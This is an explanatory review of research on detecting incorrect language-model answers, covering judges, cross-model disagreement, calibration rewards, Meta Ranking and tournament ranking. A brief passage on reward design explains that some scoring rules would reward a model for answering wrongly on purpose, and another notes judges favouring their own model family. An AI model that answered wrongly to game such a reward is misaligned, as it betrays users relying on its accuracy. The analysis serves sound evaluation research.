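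These models are well behind the current frontier. The somewhat newer GPT-5-mini also reasoned before stating its confidence in Wang and Zhang's tests, but it still ranked answers poorly on CoQA. Ma and colleagues traced overconfidence to training on checkable answers, so even if reasoning improves a model's stated confidence, the reward used to train that reasoning may inflate it. The net effect probably differs between models.

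## Do other models and trained judges catch more errors?

A model that has learned something false can repeat it in every sample, so comparing its answers won't reveal the error. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026), two models answered the same 100 TriviaQA questions, with three extra samples per question. All three extra samples supported the wrong answer for four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. Confidence stated with the answer had a much higher AUROC than agreement among samples (0.956 and 0.937, against 0.765 and 0.790), but eight or nine errors per model are too few to show how well stated confidence detects repeated errors.

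A second model may not share these errors. Outside help takes four main forms:

| Helper | Input | Training data for the task | Output | Errors it could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | Question, answer, grading instructions | None | Verdict or score, often with reasons | Mistakes that the judge can recognize from its own knowledge or reasoning |
| Learned judge | Question, one or more answers, sometimes a reference answer | Graded or compared answers | Score for each answer | Faults that the graders marked consistently |
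| Correctness predictor | Question and answer, or the answering model's internal states | Answers labelled right or wrong | Probability of being correct | Confident errors that resemble those in the training data |
| Second model, without a verdict | Question and answer, or only the question | None | Surprise, uncertainty or disagreement | Confident errors that the second model does not share |

### Can a prompted judge tell right from wrong?

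Most tests of judges measure whether their preferences match people's. That is a different skill from detecting errors, because a person may prefer a clear, well-organized answer that is wrong. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, include one test of correctness itself. It has 316 worked solutions, about 3,000 tokens long on average, and the judge must decide whether the final answer is right. These are the shares of correct verdicts, in percent:

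| Judge | No aid | Grading criteria | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 40.5 | 79.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 49.7 | 47.5 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3-Max | 53.2 | 54.4 | 82.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.8 | 55.7 | 89.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 61.7 | 59.8 | 82.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9 | 69.0 | 82.3 |

Only the first two columns describe detectors, since a detector has no access to the correct answer. Written criteria changed the results by −4 to +1 points, while a reference answer added 11 to 40 points. Apparently the judges could follow the instructions but mainly struggled to work out the right answer. Qwen3-32B's unaided accuracy fell from 49.7% to 45.9% when it reasoned before its verdict. A judge that can't solve a problem will probably also struggle to grade a solution to it.

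Judges also have weaknesses that do not depend on the difficulty of the question. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), people compared 2,205 pairs of chatbot responses in seven languages. For each pair, an annotator chose the better response or a tie on five criteria, including truthfulness. Twelve prompted judges then did the same task. On truthfulness, the best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached a macro-F1 of 53.2% (the average F1 for the three choices), compared with 27.8% for always choosing a tie. This is a weak test of fact-checking, because annotators saw no difference in truthfulness in 72% of the pairs and only one person labelled each pair.

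The test is more informative about bias. Mikhailov and colleagues tried three wordings of the grading prompt, and the same judge ranked highest under all three in only 4 of 35 combinations of language and criterion. They also reversed the order of the two responses, and the judges kept their verdict in 65% of cases on average. The judges chose whichever response came first in both orders in 15% of cases, and whichever came second in 4%. The most stable judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept about 87% of their verdicts. Grading one answer at a time removes the effect of order, but not the effect of the prompt's wording.

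Ten of the twelve judges also chose the longer response more often than the annotators did. Nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a response from its own model family showed *self-preference* of 5 to 11 percentage points. But GPT-4o-mini, which favoured its own responses by 10 points, undervalued those of an older GPT-4 by 7, and Llama 3.3 70B slightly undervalued its own. Self-preference was strongest for naturalness and overall quality, so it may affect questions of fact less. It is still a reason to choose a judge from a different family, since a detector that favours the answering model's style will tend to miss that model's errors.

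Adding more judges helped little. The five best judges agreed with one another more than with the annotators. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.46 among the judges and 0.28 between the judges and the annotators. On the comparisons that one judge got wrong, another was also wrong 69% of the time, compared with 38% overall. The five judges' majority vote had a macro-F1 of 48.9% over all the criteria, slightly below the best single judge's 49.4%.

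Asking judges for reasons did not solve the problem either. When a judge's verdict was wrong, human readers could infer the wrong verdict from 87% of the justifications and the correct one from only 2%. A coherent justification is therefore poor evidence that the verdict is right.

### Learning to judge from graded answers

A learned judge replaces the grading prompt with training. The early example is JudgeLM, which Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, built in four steps:

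1. Collect 105,000 tasks and answers to them from 11 open models.
2. Pick two answers to each task at random and have GPT-4 score both and explain its scores.
3. Train Vicuna models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on 100,000 of these judgments, keeping the rest for testing.
4. At use, give the judge a question and two answers. It writes two scores first, then optionally its reasons, and the higher score wins.

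Zhu and colleagues addressed three biases when training their judge. They added copies of the training examples with the answers swapped to reduce its preference for the first answer, and supplied reference answers to make up for missing knowledge. A judge trained only without references agreed with GPT-4 less often when it was given one (73.1%, down from 75.9%), so they randomly removed references from part of the data. The finished judge could work with or without references.

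The 33-billion-parameter JudgeLM agreed with GPT-4's verdicts 89.0% of the time without references and 89.3% with them. This mainly shows that training can teach a model to imitate GPT-4. On a separate test labelled by people, the largest JudgeLM agreed with the human labels 75.2% of the time, the smallest 65.1% and GPT-4 66.5%. These figures don't measure how well the judges detect false answers, because the task was to pick the better of two answers, and both can be wrong.

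The GPT-4 judgments that these judges learn to copy are also a doubtful guide to facts. Zhu and colleagues mention that GPT-4 gave different scores to most of the examples once it saw a reference answer. Many of its verdicts without a reference must therefore have reflected gaps in its knowledge, and a judge trained on them learns those mistakes.

In *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a judge for truthfulness instead. The judge reads only the question and a single answer. It then generates criteria suited to the question, gives each a weight $w_i$ and a score $s_i$ from 1 to 10, and returns the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i s_i$. In one example, the question asks which country hosted the 1948 Winter Olympics, and the answer is Norway. The judge gives factual grounding a weight of 60%, notes that the games took place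 in St. Moritz, Switzerland, and returns a score of 1. The method averages the scores from several assessments to reduce randomness.

The training labels come from standard question sets with known answers. A program measures how similar each generated answer is to the reference, on a scale from 0 to 1, and converts the result into a target score for the judge. A similarity of 0.83 becomes a target of 8, and the judge earns more reward the closer its score is to the target. Yang and colleagues report better results than existing detectors. The method needs a verified reference answer for every training question, so their description of the training as free of ground-truth labels is true only in the sense that nobody labels the individual answers. The similarity measure can also give a correct answer a lower score for unusual wording, so the judge may partly learn to favor the phrasing of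 the references.

### A second model's surprise

A second model can provide evidence about whether an answer is correct without being asked to judge it. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026), one model writes an answer and a second, the verifier, reads the question and that answer in a single pass. *Cross-model perplexity* is the perplexity of the answer, computed with the verifier's token probabilities instead of the answering model's.

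*Cross-model entropy* is the verifier's mean token entropy at the same positions. If Llama-3-8B answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, it may assign "1942" a high probability. The verifier, Qwen2.5-7B, assigns that token a low probability, so cross-model perplexity is high. The method requires white-box access to the verifier but needs only text from the answering model, so it can be used with commercial models that don't expose token probabilities.

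Gorbett and Jana tested seven models from five families, with up to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average AUROC over pairs in which the verifier was more accurate by over 5 percentage points:

| Method | MMLU | TriviaQA with passage | TriviaQA without passage | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's P(True) | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
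| Cross-model entropy | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
| Whether the two models' answers match | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |

Reading the verifier's probabilities worked far better than asking for its opinion, since its opinion was barely better than chance on three of the four tests. Having the verifier answer the question itself and comparing the two answers worked better still, and the difference was huge on mathematics. This is probably because most tokens in a written solution carry little information about whether the result is right, while final numbers can be compared directly. It also matters that some verifiers were much better than the models they checked. Qwen2.5-7B solved 90% of the GSM8K problems and Qwen2.5-0.5B solved 24%, so a mismatch between them nearly always means that the small model is wrong, and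 one could simply use the verifier's answer instead.

A second model improves on the answering model's own uncertainty on some tasks but not others. Across all model pairs, cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of 0.727 on MMLU, compared with 0.595 for the answering model's own token entropy. The difference was clearest when OLMo-7B answered and Qwen2.5-7B was the verifier (0.896 against 0.503). On TriviaQA without a passage, however, the answering model's own entropy was slightly better (0.779 against 0.750). MMLU answers are single letters, but a trivia answer can be worded in several ways, and a verifier may assign high perplexity to a correct answer because of its wording.

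A verifier does not always have to be stronger than the model it checks. On MMLU, the accuracy gap between the two models had almost no correlation with the quality of the signal (0.12), and models of similar size from different families gave some of the best results. On TriviaQA the correlation was 0.63, presumably because a verifier can only flag a false fact if it has learned the true one. When Qwen2.5-7B checked trivia answers from Mistral-7B, whose accuracy differed from its own by only one point, AUROC fell to 0.42, compared with 0.847 for Mistral's own entropy.

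None of the pairs had a weaker model check a stronger one, such as a small open model checking a frontier model. Yeh and colleagues got near-random results when they used open models, probably weaker than ChatGPT, to score biographies ChatGPT had written, which suggests that checking a stronger model is difficult.

### Several models answering the same question

Users without any white-box access can compare the text of several models' answers. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, start from two averages. $S_{\text{self}}$ is the similarity of a model's answers to one another, and $S_{\text{cross}}$ is their similarity to the answers of other models. They define

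$$\text{AU} = 1 - S_{\text{self}}, \qquad \text{EU} = S_{\text{self}} - S_{\text{cross}}, \qquad \text{TU} = \text{AU} + \text{EU}$$

AU (aleatoric uncertainty) measures how much a model's answers differ from each other, and EU (epistemic uncertainty) measures how much more they differ from other models' answers. Suppose a model always gives the same wrong answer, so $S_{\text{self}}$ is 1, but its similarity to the other models' answers, $S_{\text{cross}}$, is 0.3. Then AU is 0, and both EU and the total, TU, are 0.7. Adding AU and EU cancels out $S_{\text{self}}$, so TU is $1 - S_{\text{cross}}$ and measures only how far a model's answers are from those of the other models.

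They tested five chat models from different companies, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on ten tasks. To keep the comparison fair, the combined score used two answers from each of the five models, and the self-consistency score used ten from one. Averaged over the models, the combined score had a higher AUROC than the self-consistency score on every task. The gains were largest on HotpotQA (0.15), CoQA (0.14) and translation from German (0.13). When assessing Mistral-7B's answers, the combined score had a mean AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.64 for the best of the other methods, which included semantic entropy, P(True) and perplexity. On SimpleQA's hard factual questions, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o (2024) and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025).

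Cross-model disagreement added signal where repeated sampling fails. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest self-disagreement, wrong answers had clearly higher cross-model disagreement than correct ones. Hamidieh and colleagues therefore argue against systems that consult a second model only when the first seems unsure, because such systems never check the confident errors. In selective prediction on HotpotQA, accuracy at 80% coverage was 66.2% with self-consistency and 69.2% with the combined score.

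In this experiment, comparing Mistral-7B with a single model less than half its size still improved AUROC, although larger models helped more on TriviaQA. A weaker model can help without recognizing the error, as long as it agrees with correct answers more often than with wrong ones.

Disagreement between models is a poor sign of error when a question has several good answers. Used alone, it worked best on tasks where the models tended to be right on the same questions, and it worked badly on news summaries, which can differ widely and all be acceptable. Gains were also small on TruthfulQA, whose questions target popular misconceptions. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to multiple valid answers. Shared errors are another plausible cause, since models trained on similar text often learn the same misconception, and then neither self-consistency nor comparing models reveals it.

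### Training on right and wrong answers

Unlike the second-model scores above, a correctness predictor requires labels. It is a classifier trained on a model's answers, each marked right or wrong, to output the probability that a new answer is correct. The classifier can learn, for example, that the model is confidently wrong about a certain kind of question, which no amount of resampling would show. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) describes predictors that assess other models' answers, and trains a single add-on to estimate confidence for successive versions of a model, since one fitted only to an old version could go out of date.

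The alternative is to train the answering model to state its own confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this with *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards*, or RLCR. The model reasons, answers, analyses its uncertainty, and states a confidence $q$. If $a$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

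The first term rewards correctness, and the second subtracts the answer's Brier score. If the answer is correct with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

The derivative of the expected reward with respect to $q$ is $2(p-q)$, so the best confidence to state is $q = p$. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. With $p = 0.6$, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average and stating 1 earns 0.20.

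Some other rewards would give a model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose. With the Brier term alone, an honest model would earn $-p(1-p)$, which reaches its maximum of 0 when the answer is certainly correct, but also when it is certainly wrong and the stated confidence is 0. Adding a correctness reward to the logarithmic score has a similar flaw. An honest model with $p = 0.5$ would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, less than the 0 it would get for a deliberate error. Damani and colleagues prove that adding the correctness reward to the Brier score avoids this because the Brier penalty is bounded.

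They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, some of which lacked one or both of the passages needed to answer. For comparison, they gave a second copy the ordinary reward for correct answers and trained several predictors on its solutions. They then tested everything on HotpotQA and on six other question sets, including TriviaQA, GSM8K and SimpleQA:

| Method | HotpotQA: AUROC | Brier | ECE | Six other sets: AUROC | Brier | ECE |
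|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary training, answer probability | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Probe on internal states | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Separate 7B predictor | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

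RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA only slightly (62.1% against 63.0%) and greatly improved calibration. Most of the calibration gain came from the reward. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while RLCR without the written analysis had an error of only 0.09.

The results for finding errors are less impressive. On HotpotQA, the highest AUROC, 0.72, came from the average probability of the answer's tokens, which needs no correctness labels. The separate predictor's Brier score was 0.22, only just better than the 0.23 from giving every answer a confidence of 0.63, the model's accuracy. The order changed in mathematics, where the separate predictor had an AUROC of 0.78 and RLCR had 0.67 after training on mathematics problems. A variant of RLCR that was first trained on 500 example analyses matched the predictor, but its accuracy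 on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR.

The predictors transferred badly. On the six new sets, the separate predictor had a Brier score of 0.27, worse than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.54 would have had. The mathematics predictor's AUROC dropped from 0.78 to 0.55 on other subjects. RLCR's AUROC barely changed between HotpotQA and the new sets (0.69 and 0.68), but its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21. RLCR also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

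### What transfers to a new subject?

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) offer a possible reason for these drops. They trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Each model gave its confidence before answering, through a probe and a small add-on to its weights. The training target was the probability the original model assigned to the correct option. The test questions came from subjects absent from the training data.

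The correlation between confidence and accuracy averaged 0.04 when the untrained models stated their confidence as a number, and 0.73 after training. Training may not account for the whole improvement, because the researchers also used different methods to obtain the confidence before and after training.

Yax and colleagues then asked what the trained confidence followed. They compared accuracy with *output consistency*, which measures how concentrated a model's probabilities are over the $M$ options:

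$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option gets the 0.97. Its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is correct and 0.01 otherwise.

For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It was high for many questions on which the model consistently chose a wrong option, and it never fell below 25%, the chance level. On arithmetic, it correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic test problems closely resembled the training problems, while the medical ones came from separate specialties such as ophthalmology.

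The researchers tested each trained model on all the subjects to check that closeness to the training data mattered, and not arithmetic itself. For models trained on arithmetic, confidence followed accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. For models trained on science or medicine, it followed consistency on every subject, including arithmetic. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence steadily followed accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less similar to the training data. The models also learned to follow consistency early in training and accuracy only later.

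On unfamiliar subjects, then, a model trained this way mostly estimates what repeated sampling already measures. The estimate takes less computation, but it still misses errors that the model makes consistently. Yax and colleagues compare the accuracy signal to an observer who has watched the model work on a topic and remembers how well it did. The experiment covers only models with a few billion parameters, compressed to run on one processor, which answered without written reasoning. Longer reasoning could give a model more evidence of its own mistakes.

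Another experiment fits this account. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to state the uncertainty of answers it had already given to trivia and search questions. They trained one version with a Brier-style reward for predicting whether each answer was correct. They trained the other with a reward for matching a target based on the spread of its sampled answers, rescaled on labelled data to match actual error rates. On new questions of the same type, calibration error was 15.7% with the Brier reward and 7.2% with the spread-based reward. On GSM8K, which was not in either version's training data, the errors were 33.3% and 3.2%, respectively.

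The version that learned to predict its own consistency was therefore much better calibrated on the new subject. But it was no better at finding the errors there, with an AUROC of 0.667 against 0.669 for the Brier version.

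## Can comparing answers to different questions show which are wrong?

A model that gives two answers the same confidence of 0.9 may still be able to rank them by how likely they are to be right. *Cross-query ranking* uses this ability to judge an answer by comparing it with answers to different questions. JudgeLM compares two answers to the same question, which can both be wrong. Comparing a new answer with one already known to be right or wrong gives some evidence about whether the new answer is right.

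### Voting against known answers

In *Enabling Weak LLMs to Judge Response Reliability via Meta Ranking*, Liu, Kou and colleagues (2024) introduced *Meta Ranking*, a detector based on this idea. It needs a few *reference pairs*, each a question and an answer whose correctness is known. The reference answers come from the same model as the target, which is the answer being assessed. A second model, the ranker, compares the target and its question with each reference pair and either picks the more correct of the two or marks a tie. Each comparison counts as a vote, and the sum of the votes determines whether the target is judged reliable.

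Let $S_i$ be +1 if reference answer $i$ is correct and −1 if it is wrong. Let $r_i$ be +1 if the ranker prefers the target, 0 for a tie and −1 if it prefers the reference. The vote and the total over $N$ references are

$$s_i = S_i \cdot \delta_{S_i r_i}, \qquad s = \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

The detector flags the target if $s$ is below zero. The user chooses the three weights $\delta_{+1}$, $\delta_0$ and $\delta_{-1}$, of which $\delta_{+1}$ must be positive and $\delta_{-1}$ negative. For questions in English, Liu and colleagues set them to 1, 1 and −0.5, which gives these votes:

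| Reference answer | Target wins | Tie | Target loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1 | +1 | −0.5 |
| Wrong | +0.5 | −1 | −1 |

A tie therefore counts as strong evidence that the target is like the reference. Beating a wrong answer counts for less, presumably because one wrong answer can look better than another. Here is a case with two correct and three wrong references:

| Reference answer | Ranker's verdict | Vote | Running total |
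|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Tie | +1 | 1 |
| Correct | Target loses | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Target wins | +0.5 | 1 |
| Wrong | Tie | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Target loses | −1 | −1 |

The total is −1, so the detector flags the answer. A total of exactly 0 would have passed.

With a perfect ranker, the rule always classifies the target correctly. A correct target ties with the two correct references and beats the three wrong ones, which scores 3.5, while a wrong target loses to the correct references and ties with the wrong ones, which scores −4. The same reasoning works for any mix of references, so all of the method's errors come from mistaken comparisons.

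The comparisons reflect more than correctness, because the ranker is prompted to consider accuracy, relevance, completeness and clarity. It then picks the first pair, the second pair or "equally valid". For OpenAI's models the last option was "equally valid or invalid", but the open models had no option that clearly fits two wrong answers.

Liu and colleagues argue that the method avoids two known problems. The order of the references cannot affect the result because the votes are added together, whereas the order of solved examples in a prompt can change a model's reply. They also expect less overconfidence because the ranker never rates an answer on its own. The order within each comparison could still matter, as it did for the prompted judges that Mikhailov and colleagues tested.

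### The error-detection test

Liu and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese. The English questions came from eight subjects of MMLU, including abstract algebra, prehistory, moral scenarios and professional accounting. The Chinese questions came from five subjects of CMMLU, a similar exam, including world history and traditional Chinese medicine. The five development questions in each subject served as the references. LLaMA-2-chat-7B and OpenChat-3.5 answered the English questions, and ChatGLM-2-6B and Yi-6B-Chat answered the Chinese ones. All four are small open models from 2023.

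The test included four baselines:

| Baseline | Setting | When it flags an answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Not sure" option | Adds "(E) Not Sure" to the choices, without solved examples | The model picks E |
| Number of semantic sets | Five samples at temperature 0.8, with each distinct choice as one set | It has more sets than every correct reference |
| Entropy | White-box | Its entropy is lower than that of every correct reference |
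| P(True) | A model replies T or F, with the references as solved examples in shuffled order | The reply is F |

The main measure was precision, pooled over all the questions in each exam. Liu and colleagues give these figures for the strongest versions of P(True) and Meta Ranking, leaving out GPT-4-turbo because of its cost. The row marked "calculated" is not theirs. It is one minus the accuracy they report for each answering model, which is the precision one would expect from flagging at random:

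| Method | LLaMA-2 | OpenChat-3.5 | ChatGLM-2 | Yi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flagging, as published | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Random flagging, calculated | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| P(True) with OpenChat-3.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| P(True) with GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Meta Ranking with Phi-2 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Meta Ranking with GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

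Phi-2 has only 2.7 billion parameters, yet as a ranker it beat P(True) with the much stronger GPT-3.5-turbo on all four sets of answers. On LLaMA-2's answers it beat every baseline except P(True) with GPT-4-turbo. Its precision was 0.77, which was 88% of GPT-4-turbo's and implies that GPT-4-turbo's was about 0.88.

JudgeLM was a worse ranker than the general models, and it did not work for P(True) either. Liu and colleagues suspect that JudgeLM's training limits how well it generalizes. Using one reference instead of five lowered Meta Ranking's precision only slightly, while P(True) became much worse without solved examples. With a single reference, the detector flags a target if it loses to a correct reference or fails to beat a wrong one.

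### How far above chance?

LLaMA-2 answered 34.4% of the English questions correctly, so about 66% of its answers were wrong, and flagging answers at random would have a precision of about 0.66. Phi-2's precision of 0.77 is 11 points above that rate, compared with 27 points above the published random baseline. Both versions of P(True) in the table fall slightly below 0.66. On the other three sets of answers, Phi-2 beats the calculated rate by 14 to 19 points, so Meta Ranking still does better than chance on all four sets. On Yi, its margin is 14 points, compared with 2 over the published baseline.

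A line at 0.50 would be right for a different measure, such as accuracy or recall. Flagging answers by coin toss gives the right verdict half of the time and finds half of the errors, whatever the base rate. The paper describes its scores only as micro scores, calculated across a whole dataset, and does not define precision further.

The results in Japanese make the definition more doubtful. Liu and colleagues had OpenChat-3.5 answer questions from JCommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, and it was right 74% of the time:

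| Method | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) with OpenChat-3.5 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Meta Ranking with Phi-2 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Meta Ranking with Phi-2, after training | 0.55 | 0.63 |

Meta Ranking with Phi-2 had a precision of 0.34, a modest improvement on the roughly 0.26 expected from random flagging, although the paper concludes that it failed to beat random selection. Together with an F1 of 0.51, that precision implies a recall close to 1, so the detector found nearly all the errors by flagging about three quarters of the answers. The P(True) figures are impossible under the usual definitions. When 26% of answers are wrong, a precision that rounds to 0.03 allows an F1 of at most about 0.05, but the table reports 0.07. Either one of the numbers is a mistake or "precision" means something else in this table.

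The last row is for a version of Phi-2 that Liu and colleagues trained to make cross-query comparisons, using the training questions of JCommonsenseQA and MMLU. It did considerably better, but training loses the method's main advantage of needing only five labelled answers.

The Meta Ranking paper reports F1 scores on LLaMA-2's answers to show that the method does not simply call most answers wrong. Meta Ranking's scores were close to or higher than those of P(True) with GPT-3.5-turbo. This is weak evidence, because flagging all of LLaMA-2's answers as wrong would give an F1 of about 0.79, and only one score in the paper's F1 chart is higher.

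### Were the baselines given a fair chance?

The thresholds for semantic sets and entropy came from the correct answers among five references. At LLaMA-2's average accuracy, none of the five is correct about 12% of the time, which leaves no threshold. Exactly one is correct about 32% of the time, so the threshold depends on a single example. By comparison, Bakman and colleagues used 500 labelled answers to set theirs.

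Requiring a score more extreme than that of every correct reference weakens the detector further. With four options, a question can have at most four semantic sets. If the model gave all four options for a question it finally got right, no other answer could exceed that count, and the detector would flag nothing. Liu and colleagues explain the weak results by noting that such methods usually need hundreds of examples. A user with only five labelled answers would face the same difficulty, so the comparison is relevant to that user, but it doesn't show that semantic sets or entropy contain less information about errors.

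The entropy rule also appears to be reversed. Detectors normally treat high entropy as a sign of error, but the paper twice describes flagging answers whose uncertainty is *lower* than that of all the correct examples. If the program did this, it flagged the model's most confident answers and was bound to perform poorly. The description may only be a slip in the text, however. In another experiment, where flagged questions went to a stronger model, the entropy rule flagged almost nothing, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the threshold was too high, which makes sense only if the rule flags high entropy.

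AUROC would have avoided most of these problems because it needs no threshold. Liu and colleagues could have calculated it from Meta Ranking's vote total, a score that ranges from −4 to 3.5 in the worked example, and compared it with the AUROC of entropy or the number of sets. They say instead that AUROC does not apply to Meta Ranking, whose threshold is fixed at zero.

### What the references contribute by themselves

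Phi-2 succeeded as a judge even though its own accuracy on the questions was only 22.5% in English and 24.8% in Chinese, about what guessing among four options would give. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that comparing answers requires less ability than producing or checking them.

Another explanation is that the voting rule works to some extent even if the ranker cannot distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. If a ranker outputs a tie for every comparison, the total under the English weights is the number of correct references minus the number of wrong ones. The detector then flags every answer in subjects where most references are wrong and none where most are correct.

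Suppose two subjects have 100 questions each. The model is right on 20% of the first and 60% of the second, and its five references in each subject match those rates, with one correct in the first and three in the second. A ranker that always declares a tie flags all 100 answers in the first subject and none in the second. Its precision is 0.80, well above the 0.60 base rate of wrong answers, although it compares nothing. A ranker that picks among the three verdicts at random tends to do the same, since its average vote is +0.5 for a correct reference and −0.5 for a wrong one.

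This effect is informative, because a model's record on five similar questions helps predict how it will do on the sixth, but it reflects the subject rather than the particular answer. Most of Phi-2's advantage on LLaMA-2's answers could come from this effect, and the paper has no test with an uninformative ranker to check. The comparisons must contribute something in other cases, because precision on Yi's answers was 0.52 with Phi-2 and 0.73 with GPT-3.5-turbo, and both rankers used the same references.

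No published study appears to have replicated the test on newer models. The repository that THUNLP-MT (2024) set up for the code is of little help for doing so, since it takes up about four kilobytes and its last recorded change came less than a minute after its creation in February 2024. The result is promising, but it comes from a single study of small 2023 models, with an unclear measure and weak baselines.

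### Tournaments between questions

Meta Ranking returns a flag and needs labelled references. Shrivastava and colleagues proposed a way to get a full ranking of answers without them in 2025. In *relative confidence estimation*, the answering model compares its own answers:

1. The model answers every question in a set.
2. The program pairs each question with $n$ others, chosen at random. For each pair, it shows the model both questions and both answers and asks which one the model is more confident of having answered correctly.
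3. A rating algorithm treats the questions as players and the model's choices as match results, and computes a score for each question.
4. The program rescales the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.

Each question also serves as an opponent for others, so it appears in about $2n$ matches on average. The model must pick a winner each time, which removes the ties that make stated confidence coarse. The choices can be inconsistent, for example when the model picks A over B, B over C and C over A. The rating algorithm finds the scores that best fit these results.

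*Elo rating*, best known from chess, handles the matches one at a time. Every question starts at 1,000. If question $w$ beats question $l$, the algorithm first computes how likely that result was and then moves both ratings:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_l - R_w)/K}}, \qquad R_w \leftarrow R_w + K(1-P), \qquad R_l \leftarrow R_l - K(1-P)$$

Shrivastava and colleagues set $K$ to 400. In a first match between two questions rated 1,000, $P$ is 0.5, so the winner rises to 1,200 and the loser falls to 800. If the same question wins a rematch, $P$ is 0.91 and the ratings move by only 36 points. If the other question wins, $P$ is 0.09 and they move by 364 points. Surprising results change the ratings more, and the final ratings depend on the order of the matches.

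The *Bradley–Terry model* fits all the results at once. It gives each question a positive strength $s$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

The algorithm then looks for the strengths that make the observed results most probable. If A beats B in three of four matches, and B beats C in three of four, then A is three times as strong as B and nine times as strong as C. The model therefore predicts that A would beat C 90% of the time, even if they never meet. A question that wins all its matches would get infinite strength, so the algorithm adds a penalty on extreme values. Elo's formula for $P$ is the same as this one if $s = 10^{R/K}$, so the two methods make the same assumptions about a match but fit the scores differently.

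The third algorithm, *TrueSkill*, extends Elo by storing a mean and a variance for each question. The variance shrinks as the question appears in more matches.

### How well the tournaments worked

Shrivastava and colleagues tested five models from 2023 and 2024 on 14 sets of multiple-choice questions, with 250 questions from each. The sets included graduate-level science (GPQA), medicine (MedQA), common sense and eight subjects from MMLU. One baseline was direct rating, where the model gives its answer with a confidence between 0 and 1. The other was a form of self-consistency that samples 15 answers with confidences and merges them into one answer and one score. The table gives the averages over the 14 sets, with the best of the three rating algorithms for each model and measure:

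| Model | Accuracy–coverage area: direct | Self-consistency | Relative | AUROC: direct | Self-consistency | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.762 | 0.774 | 0.823 | 0.575 | 0.774 | 0.856 |
| GPT-4 | 0.782 | 0.813 | 0.823 | 0.642 | 0.730 | 0.719 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.787 | 0.811 | 0.819 | 0.627 | 0.700 | 0.713 |
| GPT-4o | 0.840 | 0.854 | 0.872 | 0.698 | 0.774 | 0.763 |
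| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.853 | 0.865 | 0.864 | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 |

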